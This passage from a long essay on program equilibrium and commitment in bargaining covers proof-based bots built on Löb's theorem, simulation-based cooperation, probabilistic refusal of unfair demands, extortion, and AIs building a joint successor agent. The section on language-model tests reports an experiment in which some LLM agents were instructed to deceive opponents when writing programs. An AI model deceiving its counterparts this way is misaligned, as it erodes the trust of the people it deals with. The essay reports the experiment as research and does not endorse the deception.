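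It would be better to examine what the other program does than how it is written, but that is hard. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament from 2013 in which contestants' programs received each other's source code. The three most successful programs ignored the code and played at random.

### Programs that search for proofs

One repair uses mathematical proof. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and colleagues proposed a program called FairBot. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines FairBot as cooperating if and only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it. The proof uses a formal system that can encode statements about programs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

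The original FairBot had unlimited time to search. Critch and colleagues study a limited version they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which searches every proof of up to k characters, cooperates if one shows that the opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. DUPOC cooperates with a program that always cooperates, as long as k is large enough to fit the short proof that it does. It defects against a program that always defects, because a sound system proves only true statements and so no proof of cooperation exists. For the same reason, no opponent can defect while DUPOC cooperates.

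When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science students and faculty, and around 95 per cent guessed incorrectly that both searches would fail and both programs would defect.

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Here, P is the statement that both programs cooperate. If P has a proof, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate, so P is true. The system can prove this implication from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.

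The argument behind the theorem is short. It uses a self-referential sentence S: "If S is provable, then both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.

1. Suppose that S is provable. Then the system can also prove that S is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task.
2. From these two facts the system can prove that both programs cooperate, since S asserts exactly that once S is provable.
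3. The programs find this proof and cooperate.
4. So if S is provable, both programs cooperate. This is S itself, and the steps so far amount to a proof of it.
5. Since S is provable, both programs cooperate.

Löb's theorem does not limit the length of the proof it guarantees, so a program with a limited search might miss it. In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a bounded version that addresses this problem. Suppose the system can show, for every k above some value, that a proof of P(k) within f(k) characters would make P(k) true, where f(k) grows faster than the logarithm of k. Then the system can prove P(k) for all k above some threshold. Roughly, a single argument covers all large values of k, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits needed to write k, so the proof fits within a large enough limit.

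The two programs no longer need the same text, or even the same programming language. DUPOC cooperates with a broad class of opponents, roughly those that reliably cooperate with anyone whose own cooperation is easy to verify. It also cooperates with a program that looks for a proof of the weaker claim that if the program cooperates, its opponent will too. The programs can also act with some randomness and still usually cooperate. If each cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the other will do so with at least that probability, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90 per cent when q = 0.95.

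Critch and colleagues suggest that two institutions might cooperate in a similar way. Each would first adopt a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. Their representatives would then inspect each other's rules and sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would not be a contract or enforce anything, but the prediction would come true because both institutions had read it. It is still a conjecture that this logic carries over from programs to institutions, whose habits are much harder to read than a few lines of code.

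The same theorem can also produce conflict. Two copies of CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", both defect when k is large, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier than DUPOC because it cooperates by default. A proof that they will defect would make them defect, and by Löb's argument such a proof exists. Each copy finds it, so neither falls back on cooperating.

### What proof search cannot settle

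In 2022 Critch and colleagues could not say for certain what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length, and checked the result with the proof assistant Lean. CUPOD is DUPOC with the words "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. In their formal system, making that exchange throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Because DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

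Other pairings depend on whether a program can prove that another program's search has failed. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof can need more characters than the search allowed. One example is a program that searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that it will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects. It cannot find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false. So the search fails and the program defects. If every failed search could be proved to fail within k characters, the program would have found a proof that it defects, which is a contradiction.

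This affects quite ordinary opponents. One program in the collection cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CUPOD. It cooperates with DUPOC only because it finds no such proof. Whether DUPOC can prove, within its own limit, that the program will cooperate depends on an unsolved problem about how long a proof of consistency must be. If it can, both cooperate. Otherwise, DUPOC defects against a program that cooperates with it.

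Bargaining needs a similar ability, because a negotiator usually has a second choice. Critch and colleagues describe a game with three actions, in which a program should aim first for mutual cooperation, then for a worse but still tolerable outcome, and only then for the most aggressive action. The second search has to take into account that the first failed, and they left open how to write such a program with bounded searches. They also left open whether a bounded program could behave like PrudentBot, an idealised program that cooperates with conditional cooperators but defects against programs that cooperate with everybody. DUPOC cooperates with programs of the latter kind, so in the example above its author gets 30 when 50 was available.

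Searching for a proof can also be slow. Going through every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that two programs could try the likely proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. That works if both programmers expect the same proof, so they again need some of the coordination that proofs were meant to make unnecessary. For programs in general, Glass considers it hopeless in practice to verify an opponent whose programmer is trying to mislead.

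### Programs that simulate each other

A program could also run the other program to see what it does. If both do this, A's program simulates B's, which simulates A's, and the simulations never end. To prevent this, Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that the program cooperate with a small probability without running the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and makes the same move.

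Suppose each program has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating outright. Each simulation in the chain then has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, so a chain contains 20 runs on average. The last program cooperates, and each program before it copies the cooperation of the one it simulated. Two such programs therefore always cooperate, without proofs or matching texts.

Now suppose B replaces its program with one that always defects. A's program cooperates 5 per cent of the time and otherwise copies the defection. B gets 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 20 = 21.5, which is less than the 30 it had before. More generally, if the chance of cooperating outright is e and B's new program cooperates with probability p, B's expected payoff is

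20 + 30e + (10 − 30e)p.

If e is below one third, B's expected payoff rises with p and reaches 30 when B always cooperates, so B cannot gain by switching. If e is above one third, A's program is too generous, and B does better by defecting.

The method also works for the 100 units. Each program demands 50 outright with a small probability. Otherwise it simulates the other program, then demands 50 if the simulated demand is 50 or less and 100 if it is more. Two such programs always split the units evenly. But if A builds its program around 90 for itself and B builds its own around 50, every simulated demand is too high for the program running the simulation, and both parties get nothing. The parties therefore still have to agree on the terms, even though simulation removes the need for a shared text.

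The chain stays short only because each program starts just one simulation. If three parties each simulate both of the others, every run that does not stop starts two more. At a 5 per cent chance of stopping, each run leads to 1.9 further runs on average, and the computation may never finish. To rule this out, the programs would have to cooperate without simulating at least half the time, which would make them easy to exploit. Even with two parties, a program that simulates a slow opponent has to wait for it. The simulating program cooperates with unconditional cooperators, as DUPOC does, but it also sometimes cooperates with a defector, which DUPOC does not do.

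Oesterheld argued that simulation takes less computation than proof. Critch and colleagues reply that a well-designed proof search could take even less, because one self-referring proof can replace a long chain of simulations.

### Tests with language models

Language models offer a rougher substitute for proof, since they can judge what a program will probably do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this by asking various models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84 per cent after they scrambled every name in the code. Models have improved a great deal since then. But the test was easier than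 judging a conditional commitment, because an opponent that always cooperates doesn't read the other program's code.

In the main experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that could read each other. The programs played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game in which a player loses two points when the other takes their coin. Each agent then studied its opponent's last program and wrote a new one, repeating this over ten matches in each of ten runs. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceivers did not substantially outperform their opponents, and they exploited the honest agents only moderately.

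Program equilibrium explains little of these results. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards versions of tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's previous move. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation between players who cannot see each other's code, so a one-shot game would have been a better test of conditional commitment.

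Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types of agent spread. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceivers were each stable.

Duclaux and colleagues ran a similar simulation for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with eight fixed programs that included DUPOC and CUPOD. The game had equilibria with full, partial and no cooperation, but the population reached full cooperation from every starting mixture they tried. For the pairings whose outcome nobody can yet determine, they had to assume one. Under the opposite assumption, about 96 per cent of the starting mixtures led to full cooperation. This is some evidence that conditional cooperators can spread, at least among these programs. It is weaker evidence about bargaining, because both players in the Prisoner's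 Dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, whereas A and B rank the 50–50 and 90–10 splits differently.

Lin and colleagues had o4-mini write a program in response to the other side's program, then revise it using error messages and payoffs. The two sides took turns. In three small coordination games, the programs reached the best joint outcome almost immediately. In a harder game, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, performance was unstable, and the researchers kept the programs from the best step. The players had no conflict of interest in any of these games. The model read the other side's program while writing its own, but the finished programs did not read each other. The experiment therefore shows that a model can adapt code to other code, which is useful for conditional commitment but is far from a program that itself makes its commitment depend on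 the other side's.

Glass's tournament used plain English instead of code. Each of its nine strategies was a short document for a game in which one player either splits 60 units evenly or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and decided what the first player's strategy implied. Over all 81 pairings, the highest score, 59.1, went to a strategy that shares with another player if and only if that player would share with it. Unconditional sharing scored 48.1 and unconditional taking 40.4. Two other models reached the same decisions in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases.

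Paraphrasing defeats exact matching but not a judge of this kind. However, when two strategies each share only if the other would, it is consistent for both to share or for both to take, as in the example of the two holidaymakers. Claude chose sharing, and Glass acknowledges that this reflects the judge and not the strategies. The payoffs also favoured conditional sharing, since a player gained about five times as much from being shared with as it lost by sharing.

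### Learning to commit

Agents can also make conditional commitments without reading each other's programs. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents by reinforcement learning in games with three stages. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees what the others propose, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all of them commit, the environment carries out the plan. If any agent declines, all of them act freely.

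In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it with a probability close to 1, and to defect whenever there was no joint commitment. Agents that learned independently ended in mutual defection, as did agents that could offer each other payments. Zhu and colleagues also tried a game in which 2, 3, 5 or 10 players decide whether to contribute to a common pool, and the agents accepted more than 99 per cent of the joint proposals. In this game, the training penalised proposals that left any player worse off than they would be without an agreement, so the agents did not reach mutually beneficial plans through self-interest alone.

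Their hardest game is closer to bargaining. In any single round, one agent can gain 2 only if the other loses 1, and without commitments both get nothing. When the agents could commit to several rounds at a time, they learned to take turns, which left both better off. But the agents had identical positions, which made taking turns as obvious a solution as an even split between similar parties.

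## Refusing an unfair demand with a chosen probability

When two programs are written to accept different divisions of the 100 units, each always refuses the other's terms and both parties get nothing. A party can instead commit to refusing only some of the time, with a probability it chooses and announces in advance. Commitments in Crawford's model also held with some probability, but the parties did not choose it.

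### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling arrived at the idea of chosen probabilities by considering threats that are too large to believe. A man in a rowing boat who threatens to tip it over unless his companion rows is unlikely to convince her, because he would drown too. If he starts rocking the boat, she has a reason to row, because it may now tip over even if neither of them wants it to. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. It works only if the threatener does not fully control whether the threat is carried out. If the man only says that he might tip the boat, he admits that the choice is still his, and his companion can expect him not to do it.

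Schelling's ideal device was a box containing a roulette wheel. Each day it would start a war with a known probability, and its owner could not switch it off until the adversary complied. The probability has to be low, because both sides run the risk while the adversary decides. At 1 per cent a week, an adversary that takes ten weeks to comply exposes both sides to a total risk of about 10 per cent.

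A probability also scales the threat to the size of the dispute. Suppose A and B are quarrelling over 10 units, which B can take by defying A, and A can threaten a disaster that would cost each of them 90. If A carries out the threat with probability r, B expects 10(1 − r) − 90r from defiance. This is negative once r exceeds 10 per cent, so a risk slightly above that is enough to deter B. In general, the smallest effective probability is

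gain / (gain + loss),

where the gain is what B wins by defying A unpunished, and the loss is what the punishment costs it compared with complying.

If threats always worked, A could just as well threaten certain disaster, since it would never have to carry out the threat. But suppose B defies A 20 per cent of the time for reasons A cannot influence, such as a garbled message. Threatening certain disaster then gives A an expected 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 units, which is worse than making no threat. Threatening a 10 per cent chance of disaster gives A 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 90 = 6.2 units. In bargaining, such failures probably often happen because the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair.

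### The arithmetic of refusal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI, proposed in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) that a party should accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under a fair one. Suppose each side gets 8 if they fail to agree. The first party thinks a fair agreement would give each side 12, while the second thinks it would give the first party 11 and itself 13. If the first party accepts those terms, it rewards the second for having a self-serving idea of fairness. If it instead accepts 10 for itself and 11 for the second party, both do better than 8, but the second still gets less than the 12 it could have had.

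A bargain like 10 and 11 may not be on offer, but a party can produce the same effect by rolling dice. Yudkowsky later put this version into a novel, and *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes it. It applies to the ultimatum game, here with A as the proposer and nothing for either party if B refuses. Let F be the share that B considers fair for A, and D the share A demands. B accepts any demand up to F. If D is larger than F, B accepts with a probability just under F/D. A's expected payoff is then

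D × (just under F/D) = just under F.

A gets F for certain by demanding F, so it gains nothing by asking for more.

With 10 units to divide and a fair share of 5, a demand for 6 meets with acceptance just under five times in six. These are the limits for several demands, and B keeps slightly below them whenever A asks for more than 5:

| A demands | B accepts with probability | A expects | B expects |
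|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5/6 (83%) | 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 5/7 (71%) | 5 | 2.14 |
| 9 | 5/9 (56%) | 5 | 0.56 |

B's probability of accepting needs to be slightly below each limit. At exactly 5/6, A would expect 5 units whether it demanded 5 or 6, so it would have no reason to avoid the demand that hurts B. In the novel's version, the margin widens as the demand grows, so A expects slightly less from demanding 7 than from demanding 6.

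The formula is Schelling's. If A demands D instead of the fair share F, A gains D − F if B accepts and loses F if B refuses, so the smallest effective chance of refusal is (D − F)/D, or 1 − F/D. Yudkowsky asked in 2013 whether the principle was already in the literature, and mentioned that someone had suggested Schelling without giving a chapter number. At least the arithmetic is in chapter 7 of *The Strategy of Conflict*. Yudkowsky tied it to an idea of fairness, so that a single rule covers every demand and leaves room for honest mistakes.

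### When each side thinks it deserves 60

Suppose that A and B are dividing 100 units and each sincerely believes that it deserves 60. A demands 60. B considers 40 fair for A, so it accepts with probability just under 40/60, or two thirds. B's possible policies compare as follows:

| B's policy towards a demand for 60 | A expects | B expects | Lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 60 | 40 | 0 |
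| Accept with probability just under 2/3 | 40 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The rule wastes about a third of the value. Accepting every time would waste nothing here, but an A that knew B accepted everything would demand 99. Always refusing deters an A willing to adjust its demand as well as the rule does, but when A demands 60 anyway, the rule saves about two thirds of the value that always refusing would waste.

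Stuart Armstrong, replying to Yudkowsky, suggested a less wasteful outcome in which each party gets what the other considers fair for it. Here each would get 40, and 20 units would be lost. Critics in the same discussion objected that a party would then lose nothing by lowering what it considers the other's fair share, so it could do so out of spite or threaten to do so as blackmail.

The parties can also end up with close to 40 each if both randomise. From A's point of view, B's rule is an unfair demand for 60. Suppose A asks for only 40 two fifths of the time and for 60 otherwise. A expects about 40 either way. B gets 60 when A asks for 40 and 26.7 on average when A asks for 60, so B's overall average is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 26.7 = 40. If A gives in slightly less often, B gets no more than the 40 that A considers fair.

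*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalizes the idea. Each party has a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited, and the parties choose an outcome that is in all of these sets and that they cannot jointly improve on. Such an outcome exists if each party can always respond to the others in a way that leaves it feeling unexploited, and if these responses vary smoothly enough with what the others do. In one example, full cooperation would give two players 1 each, but each thinks that it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. To deter unfair demands, each insists on reducing the other's payoff below 0.8 by a tenth of the amount by which its own falls short of 1.1. They end up with about 0.77 each. Without this deterrent they would get 0.8 each, so it accounts for only about 0.03 of each player's loss, and their disagreement accounts for the other 0.2.

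### What the rule takes for granted

B cannot apply the rule without some idea of a fair share. Yudkowsky assumed one and called it "magical". A fair share is hard to define because the numbers in a game measure each party's preferences on its own scale. Doubling all of A's payoffs does not change how A behaves, so "equal payoffs" has no fixed meaning. The players in Roth's lottery experiments faced the same difficulty when their prizes differed.

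B also needs to know what A stands to lose. If A has another offer worth 3 of the 10 units, a refusal leaves it with 3. For a demand of 6 to bring in less than a fair 5, the acceptance probability p must satisfy 6p + 3(1 − p) < 5, so B can accept only two times in three instead of five in six. If d is A's payoff after a refusal, the limit becomes

(F − d) / (D − d).

When refusal would be a disaster for A, the limit on B's probability of giving in is close to 1. In the game of chicken from the opening section, A gets 50 if both drivers swerve and 90 if only B does. If A loses 1,000 in a crash, B can swerve about 96 per cent of the time against an A that always drives on, and A will still do no better than if both had swerved.

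B's rule can influence A's demand only if A learns the rule first. In the usual ultimatum experiment, the players meet once and cannot talk, so B's private decision to roll a die cannot change A's offer. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* described a proposer who settles on offering a fifth of the total before hearing B's odds. B must then decide whether to follow a rule that can no longer affect the offer.

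Even if A can inspect B's policy, it may choose not to. Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that the rule settles bargaining only if nearly everybody adopts it or the other side chooses its best reply to it. B makes its policy independent of A's so that A cannot exploit it, but A can do the same by making an unconditional demand, as the principals do in the meeting-slots example. DiGiovanni doubts that advanced AI systems would all arrive at the same way of bargaining, since each may have learned from different opponents.

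This objection defeats the claim that the rule makes conflict irrational, but B may still do well to adopt the rule. Suppose B considers an even split of the 100 units fair. Some parties are stubborn and demand 60 whatever B's policy is. The others are flexible, and they learn B's policy and demand whatever suits them best. If B accepts everything, it gets 40 from the stubborn parties and about 1 from the flexible ones. Under the rule, it gets about 33 on average from the stubborn parties and 50 from the flexible ones, so the rule is better once more than about 12 per cent of the parties are flexible. If B always refused unfair demands, it would also get 50 from the flexible parties, but nothing from the stubborn ones.

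B must also carry out the odds it has announced. Once A has demanded 6 of the 10 units, B gets 4 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so rolling the die can only lose B money. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a real attempt by an employee who ran risk analytics at a financial technology company. Before an annual review, the employee told the boss how likely they were to stay: 100 per cent after the top rating, 90 per cent after an average one, 70 per cent after a below-average one and 50 per cent if put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a six on a ten-sided die and stayed. Nobody knows whether the odds influenced the rating, and the boss never saw the roll. One reader warned that the tactic could permanently damage trust in a workplace less used to thinking about risk.

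The weakest premise is that B reports its idea of fairness honestly. The rule stops A from gaining by going above F, but it does not limit how low B sets F. If B announces that A's fair share is 1 unit out of 10, A's best reply is to demand 1 and leave B with 9. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* derived the acceptance limit for an even split, then pointed out that a responder can design its refusals in the same way to extract almost everything.

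Some greedy schedules fail, such as one proposed by a reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, in which B accepts with a probability equal to the square of the share it is offered. A's best reply is to offer two thirds, which B accepts four times in nine, so B expects only about 3 units out of 10. But a B that exaggerates more skilfully will succeed against an A that only looks for its best reply. To resist, A has to treat the schedule as an unfair demand and give in only some of the time. B therefore benefits from being honest about what it considers fair only if enough of the parties it meets are also prepared to refuse unfair demands.

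A few responders that accept any demand also weaken the deterrent. Suppose one responder in ten does so and A cannot tell which. The other nine must then accept a demand for 9 of the 10 units with a probability below about 51 per cent, instead of 56, to make 5 the better demand for A.

DiGiovanni raises a related problem with the version in which two parties make a series of offers, each slightly worse for both, until their offers meet. A party that expects the other to back down without this procedure may refuse to take part, because ruling out the worst kind of conflict makes it safer for the other to demand more. The other could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded had it held different beliefs, which is harder to inspect than a rule for handling actual demands.

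### Extortion and the missing fair price

If B refuses a hard bargain, it ends up roughly where it would have been if A had never turned up. An extortionist threatens to leave B worse off than that. Asking too much for a car is hard bargaining, while threatening to burn the buyer's present car unless they pay is extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that the two have the same underlying payoff structure but different consequences. Paying an extortionist encourages others to try extortion, while a successful bargain encourages more trade.

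If A's fair share of B's money is zero, F/D is also zero, which seems to mean that B should never pay. Yudkowsky's 2013 principle also rules out giving in to blackmail. The formula that allows for A's losses gives a different answer when A loses a lot by carrying out the threat. Suppose A demands 30 units and threatens to destroy something worth 100 to B, losing 20 itself if it does so. If B pays with probability p, and A always carries out the threat when B refuses, A's expected gain is 30p − 20(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 40 per cent. At that limit B loses 72 units on average, compared with 100 if it never pays and 30 if it always does.

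B would be rash to rely on that 40 per cent, because it depends on A's cost, which A has reason to exaggerate. An extortionist for whom the destruction cost only 10 would expect a profit of 6 from the same policy, so B must base its probability of accepting on the lowest cost among the extortionists it is likely to attract. If one of them can do the damage at no cost, or gains a useful reputation from doing it, the safe probability is zero. If B knows nothing about the cost, a flat refusal is the only policy it can be sure does not reward threats.

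Always refusing also has a drawback. Some threateners have bound themselves without regard to what B would do, and B suffers the full harm each time it refuses one of them. DiGiovanni's point about bargaining applies here too. B and the threatener each hope that their own policy will shape the other's, and nothing in the structure of the game determines whose policy comes first. Whether B should ever give in depends on how many threats its policy would prevent, which cannot be calculated from a single encounter.

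A more basic objection is that refusing unfair offers is a threat in Schelling's sense, so a party that never gives in to threats should ignore B's rule and demand 9 of the 10 units. The usual reply is that B is only withholding consent, whereas an extortionist inflicts a harm B would otherwise have escaped.

That reply works for the 10 units, which neither party can have without the other, but it helps less when the parties already depend on each other. A supplier that threatens to stop deliveries is withholding consent, but a customer who has built a factory around its parts may end up worse off than if the two had never met. To call the threat extortion, we must first decide what the supplier owes the customer, which is another judgement about fairness. A landlord who would evict a non-paying tenant just to let the flat to somebody else is only giving a warning, so the tenant gains nothing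 by refusing to be influenced.

### Checking a stated probability

A single acceptance of 6 shows that B has broken a commitment to refuse every demand above 5. But if B has announced that it will accept 6 five times in six, no single acceptance or refusal shows whether it is keeping to those odds. Schelling argued similarly that a country that risks war and avoids it has little reason to revise its estimate of the danger, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. Even a long record is weak evidence, because a B that keeps to its odds will accept ten demands for 6 in a row about 16 per cent of the time. The chance of an unbroken run falls below 5 per cent only at 17 acceptances, and few parties meet that often over the same demand.

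A must therefore examine the rule itself, which is a problem if inspection costs anything. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, it takes all her money. For $2,000, she can inspect the robot and learn the probability that it will cooperate, but not whether it will.

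Bob could submit a robot that always cooperates, but Alice would still lend to one that cooperates with 99 per cent probability. By the same reasoning, he can go down to 83.5 per cent, just above the point at which lending stops being worthwhile for Alice once she has paid for the inspection. At that probability she expects to gain only $200 from the loan, which is less than the inspection costs. She therefore won't inspect, so Bob has no reason to submit a robot that cooperates at all, and Alice doesn't lend.

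Kovařík and colleagues prove that paying to inspect the odds never helps in games where the inspected party can see the other's move before acting. This includes the case of a responder who sees the demand and then rolls a die. The proof assumes that the responder sets its odds only for its own advantage, so it doesn't cover a party that sincerely keeps to a rule of fairness. But A would need some other reason to believe that B is sincere. B can make its rule easier to inspect, or even subsidise the inspection, but Kovařík and colleagues doubt that the cost can reach zero, because the inspector will always be tempted to save effort.

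The source of randomness also needs checking, but A must not be able to predict its draws. B's rule is equivalent to randomly drawing, in advance, the highest demand it will accept. With 10 units to divide and a fair share of 5, B draws the full 10 about half the time. If A could predict each draw and demand exactly that much, it would collect about 8.5 units on average. Schelling accordingly described a randomised commitment as one where the other player knows the odds but not the actual move.

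If B alone controls the die, however, B can secretly reroll if the result calls for a refusal it would regret. The employee with the ten-sided die offered to fix a seed for a random number generator in advance and publish its hash, a code computed from the seed. The boss could then have checked afterwards that the seed had not changed, but not that the employee had chosen it without checking what it would produce. Both sides can trust the draw only if neither can choose the result, and the same is true when they settle their terms by lottery.

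## Building a joint agent to carry out the bargain

Two parties can agree on terms and still have no way to hold each other to them. Suppose countries A and B both know that A would have a nine-in-ten chance of winning a war between them, and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. Both would do better if B surrendered and A compensated B for giving up its one-in-ten chance of winning. But once A has taken over, it can seize the compensation along with everything else, so B may prefer to fight.

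Within a country, courts usually prevent parties from reneging on a bargain. Program games avoid the problem by assuming that the program a party has inspected is the one that will run. Joint construction is a proposal for making that assumption true. The two parties build an agent together, both inspect it, and they hand it the resources at stake.

### From a watched successor to a joint agent

An AI system can show another system a program, but that is no evidence that it runs the program. Tim Freeman proposed a way around this on the SL4 mailing list. If A wants to prove to B that it runs a program S, they proceed as follows.

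1. A agrees to let a successor take its place.
2. A and B both monitor the manufacture of the successor, and both check that it will run S.
3. A gives the successor all its resources and shuts down.

B has watched the successor being built from start to finish and deals with it from then on, so B never has to find out what A's own program was.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, but they then have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because neither knows what the other knows. They can also merge, which avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers working for the owners. Two AIs could merge by building a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals and giving it all their resources. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it, which Dai thought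 would be much easier than checking what code an existing AI is running.

In 2009 Dai combined the two ideas. The only change to Freeman's procedure is that B also shuts down and gives its resources to the successor, whose program both parties have agreed on. Dai called the technology "secure joint construction". By then Dai no longer thought that the joint agent should just average the parties' goals, since a party might lose by merging on those terms. Dai had noticed in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) that two AIs that each need 60 per cent of the same resources, for example, would not both accept an agent with fixed weights. The joint agent can instead carry out whatever agreement the parties have negotiated.

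### The merger game

Dai conjectured that joint construction makes possible exactly the same cooperation as knowledge of each other's programs. Dai's informal reason was that AIs that could read each other's code would probably all adopt the same decision procedure, and several machines running one procedure are much like one machine in several places. Readers of the proposal stated the conjecture precisely for two parties and proved that version.

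Their version starts from any two-party game. Each party submits a joint plan for what both will do and a fallback for what it will do itself if the plans differ. If the plans are identical, the parties get the plan's payoffs. Otherwise, each plays its fallback. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the opening section, both can submit mutual cooperation as the plan and defection as the fallback. Each then gets 30, and a party that submitted any other plan would get at most 20. No program has to read another, so the parties avoid the long proofs and endless simulations of program games.

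The two kinds of game match exactly only if the plans can be correlated, meaning that both parties' actions can depend on the same random draw. In the meeting-slots example, each principal gets 3 from its favourite slot and 1 from the other's favourite. If each assistant tosses its own coin to choose between these two slots, they pick the same slot half the time and each principal gets 1 on average. If they share a single coin toss instead, they always pick the same slot and each principal's average rises to 2.

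A joint agent can toss that coin itself. Two separate programs can do the same if both parties submit the same program with a 0 or 1 attached. The programs choose slot 1 if the sum of the two numbers is even and slot 2 if it is odd. If one party picks its number at random, the sum is equally likely to be even or odd whatever the other party picks, so neither can gain by picking differently. Larger numbers produce other odds in the same way. This method fails if one party sees the other's number before picking its own, because it can then choose the slot.

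When the parties can correlate their plans, the merger game and the program game support the same outcomes, namely those that give each party at least its security level on average. The proof adapts the folk theorem for programs.

1. In the merger game, a party that would get less than its security level can submit a plan that does not match the other's, with its own safest strategy as the fallback.
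2. Any plan that gives both parties at least that much is an equilibrium if each chooses the fallback that holds the other to its security level, whatever that costs itself.
3. In the program game, both parties submit the program with a number attached, and it counts another program as a match if only the number differs. The folk theorem's argument then applies as before.

The fallbacks may have to be random. Suppose A and B each name one of two doors, and A gets 10 if they name the same door and nothing otherwise. If B's fallback names a particular door, A can name it too and get 10. If B picks a door at random, A gets 5 on average, which is the most A can guarantee itself. The first attempt at the proof did not account for this, which left a gap between the payoff a party could guarantee itself and the payoff the other could hold it to.

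### Who hands over first

In the merger game, matching plans take effect automatically. But a real joint agent can act only with the resources it has received, and one party will usually have to hand over its share first.

Suppose A and B each own a workshop that earns 40 units on its own. Together the workshops would earn 100, so the parties build a joint agent to run both and divide the earnings equally. If A hands over its workshop and B keeps its own, the joint agent earns 40 and pays each party 20. B also has the 40 from its own workshop, which makes 60. The payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

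| | B hands over | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A hands over** | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| **A withholds** | 60, 20 | 40, 40 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma again. Whoever hands over first can be exploited, because the other party then gets 60 by withholding and only 50 by keeping its word. Both can foresee this, so neither goes first, and the joint agent has nothing to run.

Dai's solution was to write the missing case into the joint agent's program. If B withholds its resources, the agent acts exactly as A would have acted alone, and if A withholds, it acts as B would have. It carries out the joint plan only when it has received both shares. The payoffs become:

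| | B hands over | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A hands over** | 50, 50 | 40, 40 |
| **A withholds** | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |

A can now go first without risk. If B follows, A gets 50, and if B doesn't, the agent runs A's workshop for A and earns the 40 that A would have earned anyway. B gains 10 by following. The order no longer matters, but the agent has to be able to tell whether it has received everything it was due. For example, a party that hands over an empty building and keeps the tools should count as having withheld.

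Dai pointed out that adding this step to the merger game doesn't change its outcomes, since the joint agent can play the fallbacks if somebody withholds. The equilibria are indeed the same, but a party is protected only if its fallback is something it would willingly do. Suppose A could wreck B's workshop, losing 30 itself. A plan that gives A 95 and B 5 is then an equilibrium, with the wrecking as A's fallback. If A hands over first and B refuses, the joint agent wrecks B's workshop and leaves A with 10 instead of 40. Handing over is therefore free of risk only if both parties prefer the terms to what they would get alone and the agent isn't used to carry out threats.

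The parties could also keep separate successors, as in Freeman's original procedure, but one party would have to be replaced first, and each successor would have to know that the other considered the deal settled. If B could cut the connection between them at the right moment, A's successor might cooperate while B's defected. In a related discussion, Dai suggested that the successors exchange 1s and 0s chosen partly at random, and that each consider the deal settled once it had received enough 1s before a deadline. Neither would send more than one 1 beyond the number it had received. To cheat, a party would have to guess when cutting the connection would leave only one successor with enough 1s, and the chance of guessing correctly falls towards zero as the required number rises. A joint agent avoids this problem because only one machine decides whether the deal is on.

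### Resources that cannot be divided

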